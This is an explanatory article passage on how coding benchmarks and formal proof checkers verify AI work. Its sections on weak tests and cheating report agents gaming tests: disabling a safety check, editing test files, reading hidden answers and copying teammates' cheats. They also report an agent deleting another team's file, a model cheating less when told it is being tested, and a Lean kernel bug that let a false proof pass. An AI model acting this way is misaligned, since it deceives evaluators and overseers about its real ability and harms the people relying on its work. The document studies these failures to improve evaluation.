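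The score doesn't look like a lucky run. In five later runs without the special final round, the system averaged 521.72 points and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8. Only the lower end of that range is below the best human score.

Another experiment separates the model's contribution from that of the loop. A small model scored 130 points on IOI 2025 with one attempt per problem. Training on contest problems raised its score to 291, and adding the GenCorrect loop raised it to 468, so training and the loop contributed about equally. Without the contest training, the model reached only 272 points, even with 200 candidates and no limit on submissions.

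### One final answer and no feedback

The strongest models no longer need the judge's help on these problems. On 29 October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra both had perfect scores on Vals AI's *IOI* (2026), a benchmark that covers three years of the olympiad. GPT-6.1 Sol had 96.89% and Claude Opus 5.5 95.06%.

In this benchmark, each model works inside a general-purpose coding agent with a C++ compiler and the files a contestant would receive. It can write and run its own tests, but it has no internet access and can't submit to the judge or see its score. When it stops, Vals AI grades the one program left in its workspace. An earlier version of the benchmark gave models a grading tool, and Vals AI warns against comparing the two sets of scores.

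These conditions are stricter than the students' in one respect, because the students could see their scores and try again. Memorised solutions can't explain the whole result, because the 2026 problems came out after the developers had trained these models, and a perfect average requires a perfect score on that year too.

The amount of text systems generate is a better measure of the change since 2022 than the number of candidates. The token counts below are rough estimates based on published lengths and totals, and the models differ in size.

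| System | Candidates per problem | Tokens per problem | Submissions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaCode, 2022 | Up to 1,000,000 | Up to 770 million | 10 |
| GenCluster, 2025 | About 32,500 | 1.2 billion, and as many again for the tournament | 50 |
| GenCorrect, live run, 2026 | 1,800 | About 150 million | 50 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Vals AI, 2026 | 1 final program | About 1 million | 1 |

GenCluster sampled about a thirtieth as many candidates as AlphaCode but generated more text, because each candidate included a long chain of reasoning. The number of candidates can therefore fall while the amount of search grows. By late 2026, however, the total amount of text generated had also fallen.

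Much of the remaining work takes place within a single attempt. *LiveOIBench*, which tested 34 models on problems from recent informatics olympiads, found that stronger models do better by putting more effort into focused analysis and verification rather than exploring many random ideas. Loops outside the model can still help where there is room to improve. *Solvita* (2026) reports that an agentic loop raised three models from Codeforces ratings of 2,700–2,850 to 3,000 or more.

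The best models now need the contest judge only for the final grade. They can check their own programs before then because contest problems are unusually easy to test. The problem statement defines a right answer exactly, and it is often easy to write a slow program that follows the definition literally, whose answers the model can compare with those of its submission. A model asked to design a good user interface has no such program to compare its work with.

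## Weak tests and leaked answers

Contest organisers write their tests to catch wrong programs, but many research benchmarks use tests that had another purpose. SWE-bench, for example, reuses the tests that programmers wrote to check one particular fix. Four faults can distort a score on such a benchmark:

| Fault | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| The tests accept wrong code | Raises it |
| The tests reject right code | Lowers it |
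| The answer is in the training data or the task's environment | Raises it |
| The agent alters or exploits the test | Raises it |

### Wrong code that passes

In 2022, DeepMind's AlphaCode team checked by hand how often weak tests accept wrong programs. For each dataset, they took 50 problems where a billion-parameter model had passed the tests, and read one passing program per problem. The programs were wrong for 60% of the problems from APPS, 30% from HumanEval, and 62% from a first version of CodeContests, the team's own dataset.

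The team then added tests to CodeContests. They made small random changes to existing inputs and kept a changed input only if 30 correct human-written programs all gave the same output for it. They also removed problems that still had too few tests. These steps cut the false positive rate to 4%, although nearly half of the accepted programs were still wrong or too slow for the contest. The first three percentages aren't a fair comparison of the datasets, because the model had 200 tries at each HumanEval problem, 10,000 at each APPS problem and a million at each CodeContests problem.

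EvalPlus, a 2023 project, strengthened HumanEval in a similar way. It took inputs written by a language model, varied them automatically, and used a reference solution to compute the correct outputs. This gave HumanEval about 80 times as many tests, and pass rates fell by as much as 29%. Some models also changed rank.

On real software, a wrong patch can look quite reasonable. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, give an example from SymPy, a mathematics library. SymPy refuses to create a point in the plane if one of its coordinates is imaginary. A user reported that it also refused the ordinary point (1, 2) when automatic evaluation was off. In simplified form, the original check, an AI tool's patch and the human fix were:

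```python
# Original
if any(im(a) for a in coords): raise ValueError

# AI tool's patch
if evaluate and any(im(a) for a in coords): raise ValueError

# Human fix
if any(im(a).is_zero is False for a in coords): raise ValueError
```

Here `im(a)` is the imaginary part of a coordinate. With evaluation off, it stays an unevaluated expression, which Python treats as true even if its value is zero. The human fix tests whether the imaginary part is definitely not zero, while the AI tool's patch skips the check whenever evaluation is off. The reported crash disappears and the benchmark's tests pass, but SymPy will now accept a point with an imaginary coordinate.

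SWE-bench misses some errors because it runs only the test files that the human programmers changed along with their fix. Wang and colleagues ran the rest of each project's tests on 877 passing patches that three tools had written for SWE-bench Verified. They found that 7.8% of the patches broke something that the human fix did not. Removing those patches lowered the tools' scores by 4.5 points on average.

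They then had a language model write tests meant to expose differences in behavior between each patch and the human fix. This flagged 29.6% of the patches. In a sample of 77 flagged patches, they judged 22 to be wrong and four to be right, and could not decide about the other 51. Counting only the clear errors, they estimate that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong. If the undecided ones were all wrong too, the figure would be about 31%.

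An earlier study, *SWE-Bench+* (2024), put the share of incorrect fixes at 12.75% and classed 31% of passing patches as suspicious because of weak tests. Its results aren't directly comparable with the 7.8% because it covered 251 patches from a single GPT-4-based agent on the full SWE-bench, which contains many badly specified problems that OpenAI's reviewers later removed to make the Verified version.

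Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) give the highest estimate based on a large sample in *SWE-ABS*. They had GPT-5 write tests for untested code near each fix. GPT-5 then wrote deliberately wrong patches that still passed, and more tests to catch them. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 (19.78%) of 11,041 previously passing patches from the 30 leading agents. The top agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, which moved it to fifth place.

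Added tests can also be too strict. Yu and colleagues found that in 53 of the 500 tasks, their new tests required details specific to the human fix, so they corrected those tests. If they had excluded those tasks instead, the rejected share would have been about 15%.

Yu and colleagues' main example also shows how hard it is to define a wrong patch. The issue asked for a change in the way Django, a web framework, passes a database password to another program. Twenty-five patches failed the new test because they didn't convert a password stored as a number into text. According to their summary, the issue doesn't mention such passwords. Part of the spread between 7.8% and 19.78% therefore comes from the definition, because breaking one of the project's own tests is a stricter standard for calling a patch wrong than mishandling an unusual input.

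### Right code that fails

CodeContests includes human-written programs that passed the original contest's judge. When Brown and colleagues ran the Python programs on the dataset's tests, 35 of 122 problems had at least one program that failed. A common cause is that a problem has several correct outputs but its test accepts only one.

SWE-bench Lite has flaky tests, which can give different results for the same patch. Even the human fix occasionally failed some of them, so flakiness can lower a score as well as raise it.

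Over-strict tests are a bigger problem on SWE-bench Verified, according to an audit in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The audit covered 138 of the 500 problems, which were the ones that the o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found that 59.4% had faults serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible:

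- On 35.5%, the tests insisted on details of the implementation. One set of tests imports a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue doesn't mention, so a patch that solves the problem under another name fails.
- On 18.8%, the tests checked extra functions. One human fix had dealt with three separate issues, and the model saw the description of only one.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

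The 59.4% is a share of the audited problems, which is about 82 problems, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark. If the 362 unaudited problems are sound, a perfect programmer with no inside knowledge would score roughly 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%.

These faults lower scores, whereas those that Yu and colleagues found raise them, and the same benchmark can have both. OpenAI audited problems that a model often failed, so it was unlikely to find tests that accept wrong code, which are mostly on problems that models pass.

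OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that one too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports the audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them for closer study. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). Software engineers, with five assigned to each task, found 249 (34.1%).

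Most of the faults, such as over-strict tests and descriptions that leave out a requirement or point to the wrong behaviour, lower scores. Only tests that check too little of the requested feature raise them. The agents gave this as the fault on 4.1% of all tasks, and it was the engineers' most common label for 9.4%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and it withdrew its recommendation.

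Models nevertheless reached a pass rate of 80.3% on the same tasks. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, the best model must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 7.7% of the benchmark. Tests that check too little can account for 4.1 percentage points of that. On the remaining tasks, which make up at least 3.6% of the benchmark, the model met a requirement that the description omitted or contradicted. It may have inferred the requirement from the surrounding code, remembered the human fix or found a way around the test.

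The 4.1% and 9.4% figures probably underestimate the share of tasks whose tests accept wrong code, because the people and agents looked closely only at flagged tasks. Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests on 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that at least one agent had passed, and scores on them fell by an average of 16.46 points. The drop on SWE-bench Verified was slightly smaller, at 14.56 points, so harder problems don't necessarily come with better tests.

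### Answers within reach

SWE-bench's problems come from public code, which developers also use to train models. OpenAI noticed the effect of this overlap when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its researchers had considered almost impossible. The tests for one task required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description didn't clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from Django's release notes.

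OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the human fix, or exact wording from the problem, for some tasks. Since GPT-5 had the answers and could adapt its questions, this is good evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks, but it doesn't measure how many points they gained from this.

Leaked answers matter more when the tests are also too strict. A model can pass a fair test through skill or memory, but if a test requires a name that nobody could work out from the description, memory may be the only way to pass. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points on the benchmark, and the best score had risen by six points in the previous six months. This shows why OpenAI stopped reporting the score, though it doesn't prove that memory accounts for the rise.

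Agents can also find answers in the task's environment, even if the model never saw them in training. SWE-bench gave agents a copy of each project with its history, which sometimes included changes made after the issue was reported. An agent could search the history for the fix. After other users reported this, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its own evaluation logs and found that Claude Opus 4 had viewed some later changes but not the fix for its task.

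CAISI had also left internet access on so that agents could install software. On two of 498 tasks, o3 used that access to read a newer version of the library that already contained the bug fix.

*SWE-Bench+* reports that for about a third of the passing patches it examined, the issue report or the comments below it contained the solution. A programmer at work could use that help too, so the success is real, but it shows little about whether the model could have found the repair without it.

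### Agents that exploit the test

CAISI found that o4-mini passed five of the 498 tasks with code that would clearly not work as a real fix. In one task, a safety check failed when certain names overlapped. The description suggested removing the duplicates, but o4-mini disabled the check. Several models also edited the test files, but this didn't help them pass because the grader restores the original files before running the tests.

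These cases are too rare to change a score much, but in some other tests cheating makes a large difference. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited every run. With the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. They cheated by looking up published solutions or reading the secret answer from the test system's files. The harshest prompt against cheating cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. The 26.1% may understate the models' ability, since a model that looked up an answer might have been able to solve the task honestly.

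In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios that the company keeps private. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the scenarios cover 11 environments, and the company ran each variant five times. The results include:

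| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), so the order of the leading models is uncertain, but the gap between the top and bottom models is far too large to be due to chance.

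Gray Swan's rates can't simply be subtracted from a model's benchmark scores, because they include overstepping a boundary as well as tampering with a scorer. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file another team was still using. The scenarios also offer opportunities to cheat that a well-built benchmark may not.

A low rate may partly reflect a model's awareness that it is being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tested this on one task with a planted shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a line at the start of the prompt identified the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rates for Fable 5.1 were 57% without the line and 53% with it. The experiment was quick, and peralice calls it very tentative.

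Detecting cheating is also imperfect. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses a language model to look for cheating in its logs and treats the resulting counts as lower bounds. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids this problem by planting loopholes whose use a program can detect. This makes the count reliable for the planted loopholes, but not for any the designer didn't foresee.

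### Why more attempts make weak tests worse

False positives build up over repeated attempts, as lucky guesses do. If a model can't solve a problem but the tests accept 1% of its wrong programs, it has a 63% chance of getting credit within 100 attempts. Measured pass@k can therefore approach 100% even when every program is wrong. If the system must submit one of the accepted programs, the same errors produce the ceiling on accuracy that Stroebl and colleagues measured.

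Over-strict tests have the opposite effect. Suppose a model always writes a correct patch, but the tests reject 95% of its patches because they use a different function name. The model would score 5% with one attempt, but with 100 attempts it would almost certainly use the required name at least once. False negatives therefore matter less as k grows, while false positives matter more, so a benchmark with both faults can underrate a model at pass@1 and overrate it at pass@100.

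Flaky tests also inflate pass@k when k is large. If each wrong patch has a 10% chance of passing a test run, at least one of 250 wrong patches is practically certain to pass.

These calculations assume independent attempts. A system that learns from its attempts can do more damage, because later attempts can reuse a hole in the tests that an earlier one found. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with over 20,000 agents, which could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

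Most agents copied the cheat even when it was marked as rejected. Vaid also gave agents a new problem with an empty record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. This suggests that a generate-and-test system that puts earlier attempts into later prompts should delete a cheat from the record as well as refuse it credit.

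### Repairs

Hiding the tests makes it much harder for an agent to fit its code to them, and restoring the test files before grading undoes any edits the agent made to them. To keep the agent from looking up the answer, its environment also needs to exclude later versions of the code and open internet access. But none of these measures makes the tests more thorough. SWE-bench's tests were hidden from the model, and they still accepted the faulty SymPy patch.

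The cheapest way to catch wrong code that passes is to run all of a project's existing tests, which was enough to catch the 7.8%. Writing new tests catches more and has become affordable. Yu and colleagues put their cost at $4.98 for each task they strengthened, compared with $80 for an earlier method. But their method needs a reference solution, so it suits benchmarks better than new work. Someone also has to check that the new tests accept correct programs that differ from the reference, or the repair will replace false positives with false negatives.

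Testing models on new problems keeps them from relying on memorised answers. Contests supply new problems every year, and OpenAI recommends paying experts to write tasks privately, as it did for GDPval, its benchmark of professional work. But a problem is only new until its solution enters the training data, and new problems can also have weak tests.

The most broadly useful fix is to have people read a random sample of the accepted work. Reading only the failures, as in OpenAI's first audit, finds tests that are too strict but misses those that are too weak. The sample doesn't have to be large. If a fifth of the accepted patches are wrong, checking 100 of them will estimate that share to within about eight percentage points. For agents, reviewers also need the record of what the agent did, because an answer copied from the internet can be correct.

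Human review works only if the task defines a right answer clearly enough. For each doubtful patch they read, Wang and colleagues had the issue, the human fix and a test on which the patch and the fix behaved differently, but they still couldn't judge two-thirds of them. They attribute this partly to vague issue descriptions. More tests won't help with those patches until someone decides what the program is supposed to do.

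## Proofs checked by machine

A proof checker is the closest thing to an oracle verifier, because a proof covers every case, while a test suite only samples them. In 2024 a system built around a proof checker finished one point short of a gold medal at a school olympiad. In November 2026 a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in a form that the same checker could verify.

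### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language in which people can also write theorems and proofs. This is a complete theorem:

```lean
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P := ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

`P` and `Q` stand for any two claims, and `h` is a proof that both hold. Everything before the `:=` is the formal statement that "Q and P" follows from "P and Q". The rest is the proof, which pairs the right half of `h`, a proof of Q, with the left half, a proof of P.

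Lean treats a statement as a type, like "whole number" or "list of names", and a proof as an object of that type. A small program called the kernel works out the object's type and checks that it matches the statement. In the example, the pair proves "Q and P", as required. If the writer had put the halves in the wrong order, the pair would prove "P and Q", and the kernel would reject it. The kernel checks every step of a longer proof in the same way.

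People rarely write long proofs in this form. They use tactics, which are commands that search for the missing steps and pass the finished proof to the kernel. A tactic may search inefficiently or contain a bug, but it can't make the kernel accept an invalid proof, as *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* explains for a small proof assistant of the same design. The same is true of an AI model that writes proofs. Proofs can also cite earlier results from Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems.

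### Why retries are harmless

If the kernel is sound, meaning that it never accepts a wrong proof, extra attempts can't produce the false positives that build up with weak tests. A proof accepted on the millionth attempt is as trustworthy as one accepted on the first, even if it was found by luck, and the failed attempts before it only add to the compute used.

The kernel rejects a proof with the right idea and one gap, and a very long proof can exhaust the computer's memory, but these failures only waste time.

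The kernel can also check a proof in pieces, which makes the search much shorter. Suppose a proof consists of 100 lemmas (intermediate results), and the generator has a 10% chance of proving each one per attempt. If it had to prove all of them in the same attempt, it would need 10^100 attempts on average. If the system checks each lemma separately and keeps the ones that pass, it needs about 1,000 attempts at individual lemmas. As with the combination lock whose dials click, much of the saving comes from the verifier. But someone or something first has to think of 100 true lemmas that together give the theorem. The kernel can't do that, though it can confirm that a proposed set is sufficient.

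All of this assumes the statement is fixed. A system that can reword the statement as well as retry the proof may end up proving an easier statement.

### AlphaProof

AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, showed in 2024 how far this kind of search could go. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes its training:

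1. A version of the Gemini language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean.
2. AlphaProof searched for a proof or a disproof of each one, trying possible steps in Lean.
3. Each proof that passed the check became training material, which helped the model with harder problems.

*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) puts the number of training problems at 80 million.

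Mistranslations probably did little harm at this stage. If Gemini left out a condition, the result was a different problem, possibly a false statement, but a proof or disproof of it was still correct mathematics that the system could learn from. At the olympiad, a mistranslation would have meant solving the wrong problem, so people translated the six problems by hand.

AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest, which only five human contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal.

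The students had two sessions of four and a half hours each. The AI systems finished one problem within minutes but took up to three days over others. AlphaProof also continued training during the contest, on variations of the contest problems it had generated, until it found a full proof. The medal comparison therefore overstates how well the system did relative to the students, but the extra time does not make the proofs less correct.

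### From contests to the Riemann hypothesis

Lean-based systems soon reached the top level in mathematics contests. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), the Aristotle system performed at gold-medal level on the 2025 olympiad. On the 2025 Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates, Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems, and AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent solved all 12.

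AI systems also began translating long, known proofs into Lean, a task mathematicians call autoformalisation. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) gives figures that show how much faster formalisation has become. People spent about 20 work-years formalising the proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, and wrote about 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, which its AI had generated in 11 days. Line counts exaggerate the difference, because AI-written proofs contain a lot of padding. Pruning cut an AI system's formalisation of a result on sphere packing in 24 dimensions from about 500,000 lines to 200,000.

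Mathematicians already had proofs of those theorems, but nobody had one of the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line in the complex plane. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that this would give the best possible bound on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value.

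On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean and has no accompanying paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres 2026) cites a *Quanta* report that the work took months of repeated, expert-guided effort. Alpöge's guidance was therefore part of the system, and the result doesn't show what Claude would have done alone. But any failed attempts during those months don't make the final proof less certain.

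### Which theorem the code proves

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, published a guide to claims of this kind, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He recommends asking four questions about any Lean code, particularly if an AI wrote it:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
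4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

To show how a translation can go wrong, Buzzard gives this version of Fermat's Last Theorem:

```lean
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

In words, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for any natural numbers a, b and c. It looks right, but in Lean the natural numbers, ℕ, include 0. If a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3, both sides equal 0, so the statement is false. Anthropic's version avoids the problem by requiring a, b and c to be greater than 0, as Asher (2026) shows in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*

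The false version compiles because a statement can be well formed without being true. But no proof of it will compile, so anyone who tried to prove it would eventually notice the mistake. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose someone required a, b and c to be positive but also accidentally required c to be smaller than a. Then aⁿ alone is larger than cⁿ, and the proof takes a line or two. The kernel would rightly accept that proof, and the file might still be labelled as Fermat's Last Theorem.

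For current research, even reading the statement can be a lot of work. Mathlib doesn't yet define everything that the Hodge conjecture refers to, so one formal version of the conjecture depends on over 10,000 additional lines. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The meaning of the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the list's exceptional cases. He considers the proof's existence the best evidence that the statement is right.

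That evidence is good but one-sided. If a definition described the wrong group, a real group would probably be missing from the list, making the theorem false and impossible to prove. But a definition that covered groups it shouldn't would only make the theorem easier to prove.

OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers on 6 October 2026, and about 290 of the results came with Lean code. Buzzard found that in about 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper gives a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise, but at most about 252 of the 722 papers (35%) have Lean code for their main theorem. A reader who assumed that Lean code always covered the main theorem would overcount these papers by about 15%.

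Buzzard added in November that many of the files had not yet gone through all four tests, though he had no reason to expect any to fail. The papers without Lean code are less protected against mistakes, and a sign error has already invalidated three of them.

A Lean proof may differ from the written proof even when both prove the same theorem. OpenAI published a written proof and a Lean proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up when an outside force acts on the fluid. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that the two proofs don't correspond. They also argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, a problem no algorithm can solve.

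Despite that general result, people can still check a particular translation, just as they can show that a particular program stops. A mismatch between the proofs means that the written argument needs its own review, but it doesn't cast doubt on the theorem that Lean checked. Asher found similar differences in the intermediate results of Anthropic's Fermat proof, but none showed an error in either the Lean code or the mathematical literature.

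The Riemann proof was in a much better position on this first question. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted, so the system that had to prove the statement didn't write it. Alpöge announced a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which covers many related functions, but the certificate that the Lean community issued the next day names only the original hypothesis.

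### Compiling the code and comparing the statement

Few people can compile proofs of this size. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its Fermat proof, his own machine soon ran out of memory, and Anthropic then lent him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes. He had isolated the code from the rest of his computer because a program written by an AI could in theory delete his files.

Lean code can compile without proving what it appears to prove. It can add an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof, or change the meaning of a word in the statement. Lean's reference manual treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious, whether or not anyone meant to deceive, and recommends checking them with a tool called comparator.

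A person first writes the intended statement in a separate, trusted file. Comparator compiles the submitted code in isolation and exports the proof as plain data. It then checks that the submission proves the intended statement, uses only permitted axioms and passes the kernel.

The ticks in Lean's editor are a weaker check. In *A “proof” of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), Ilunga shows a nonsensical proof of the theorem with ticks beside it. The cause was a bug in how Lean cut up pieces of text, not in the kernel.

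*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof. Two independent tools, one of them comparator, confirmed that it proves exactly Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.

### A bug in the kernel

The remaining possible source of error is the kernel itself. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. The disproof was wrong, but it passed both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language.

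de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains how it worked. Lean lets users define a type in terms of itself, such as a tree whose branches are a list of smaller trees. To handle this, the kernel builds a simplified copy of the outer type, here the list. If the outer type had a parameter that its construction rules never used, the parameter disappeared from the copy, and the kernel didn't check what the user had put there. An invalid expression in that place could lead to a proof of "False". In logic anything follows from a false statement, including the failure of the Collatz conjecture.

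Nanoda did check that place, but the version in use was a week old and still had an unrelated bug that its developers had already fixed. The false proof contained an expression that the other checker ignored and Nanoda wrongly accepted. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short example and reported it, and Lean's developers had a fix ready one hour later.

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, argued in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that Lean's kernel does too much, since other systems build types like these from simpler rules outside the kernel, where a mistake can't produce a contradiction. He also knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed.

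The second point soon looked weaker. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used a cybersecurity AI to look for more bugs in Lean's kernel, and the checker nanoda caught every one the AI found. That supports using several checkers, though these were deliberate attacks on the kernel, not errors in anyone's mathematics. Paulson's case for a smaller kernel still stands, and Lean's developers are now simplifying theirs.

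A bug of this kind differs from a test suite that accepts 1% of wrong programs because honest but mistaken proofs don't trigger it at random. Lean's ordinary input checks catch the invalid expression, so exploiting the bug requires bypassing them and sending the definition straight to the kernel. A million ordinary retries would therefore add almost no risk, but a system looking for bugs could benefit from every retry. As of *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit Lean in this way without being told to. That is reassuring, but agents do cheat on programming benchmarks, so the extra checks are still worth keeping.

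### A checker with its own proof

Joachim Breitner responded with con-leche, a checker for Lean proofs that comes with a proof of its own soundness. Claude wrote the checker and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. As de Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, the proof shows that anything con-leche accepts has an interpretation in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. "False" has no such interpretation, so con-leche can't accept a proof of it. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

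This rules out programming mistakes in the checker's method, but it assumes, among other things, that the set theory is consistent. That theory is slightly stronger than the standard version because it adds infinitely many very large infinities called inaccessible cardinals. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, note that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when this extended theory is. Few mathematicians would worry about this assumption.

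The software that turns con-leche into a running program could also have bugs. Breitner therefore used AI to translate the checker into the language Rust, as con-ron, and proved that the translation follows the same method. The same bug is very unlikely to occur in the software for both languages. The verification is also slightly circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. A bug in the kernel would matter only if it had let through a faulty proof and con-leche was faulty too.

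When the Riemann proof was released, volunteers ran it through the official Lean kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several independent checkers, and all of them accepted it. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it within about a day. No panel of human referees could have checked 17 million lines of new mathematics nearly that fast.

### Checking and understanding

The computer scientists Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis objected to this approach in 1979, in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process in which colleagues read the proof, explain it to each other, simplify it and use it in their own work, finding mistakes along the way. Nobody will do this with a formal verification, they said, because it is too long and tedious. They were writing about proofs that computer programs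 are correct, but their objection applies equally well to 17 million lines of Lean.

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, writes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes results that pass Lean, but that this is basically an appeal to authority. In his view, mathematicians gain knowledge by trying to refute a claim in their own minds until they can see why the attempt fails, and a certificate doesn't give them that experience.

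The objection confuses whether a theorem is true with why it is true. Machines now have a better record than human readers at checking whether very long proofs are correct. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. According to Torres, another mathematician had been reading it for months. About eight hours after it went online, Vakil added that several people using AI models had reported problems in it.

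The social process also continues. People vetted Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, argued over the kernel's design and compiled the code on their own machines. They examined a few definitions and a small program, which is more realistic than reading the whole proof.

DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis are right about understanding. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who expected the Riemann proof to hold up, also expects mathematicians to need years to distil its ideas. A formal proof may help them, because they can examine any step knowing that it is sound. But until someone extracts the ideas, mathematicians can do little more than cite the theorem. This matters less for a claim about capability, because the system has still produced a correct proof even if nobody can follow it.

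## Olympiad proofs written in ordinary language

A mathematician can follow a proof written in ordinary language, but no program can certify it. A system that writes such proofs has to judge its own drafts, and only the people who mark its submission can give an authoritative verdict. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) therefore tests whether generate-and-test still works when the verifier is a language model.

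### The 2025 gold medals

In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 of 42 points on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems, enough for gold. Both solved the first five problems and failed the sixth, on which only six of the 630 students got full marks. Willison writes in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that neither system used Lean or any other tool. OpenAI had declined the IMO's invitation to a Lean version of the contest because it was working on reasoning in ordinary language.

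*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that former IMO medalists graded OpenAI's proofs, while Google DeepMind's score was officially certified. OpenAI's score is therefore less authoritative, but the company published its proofs, so any mathematician could check the grading.

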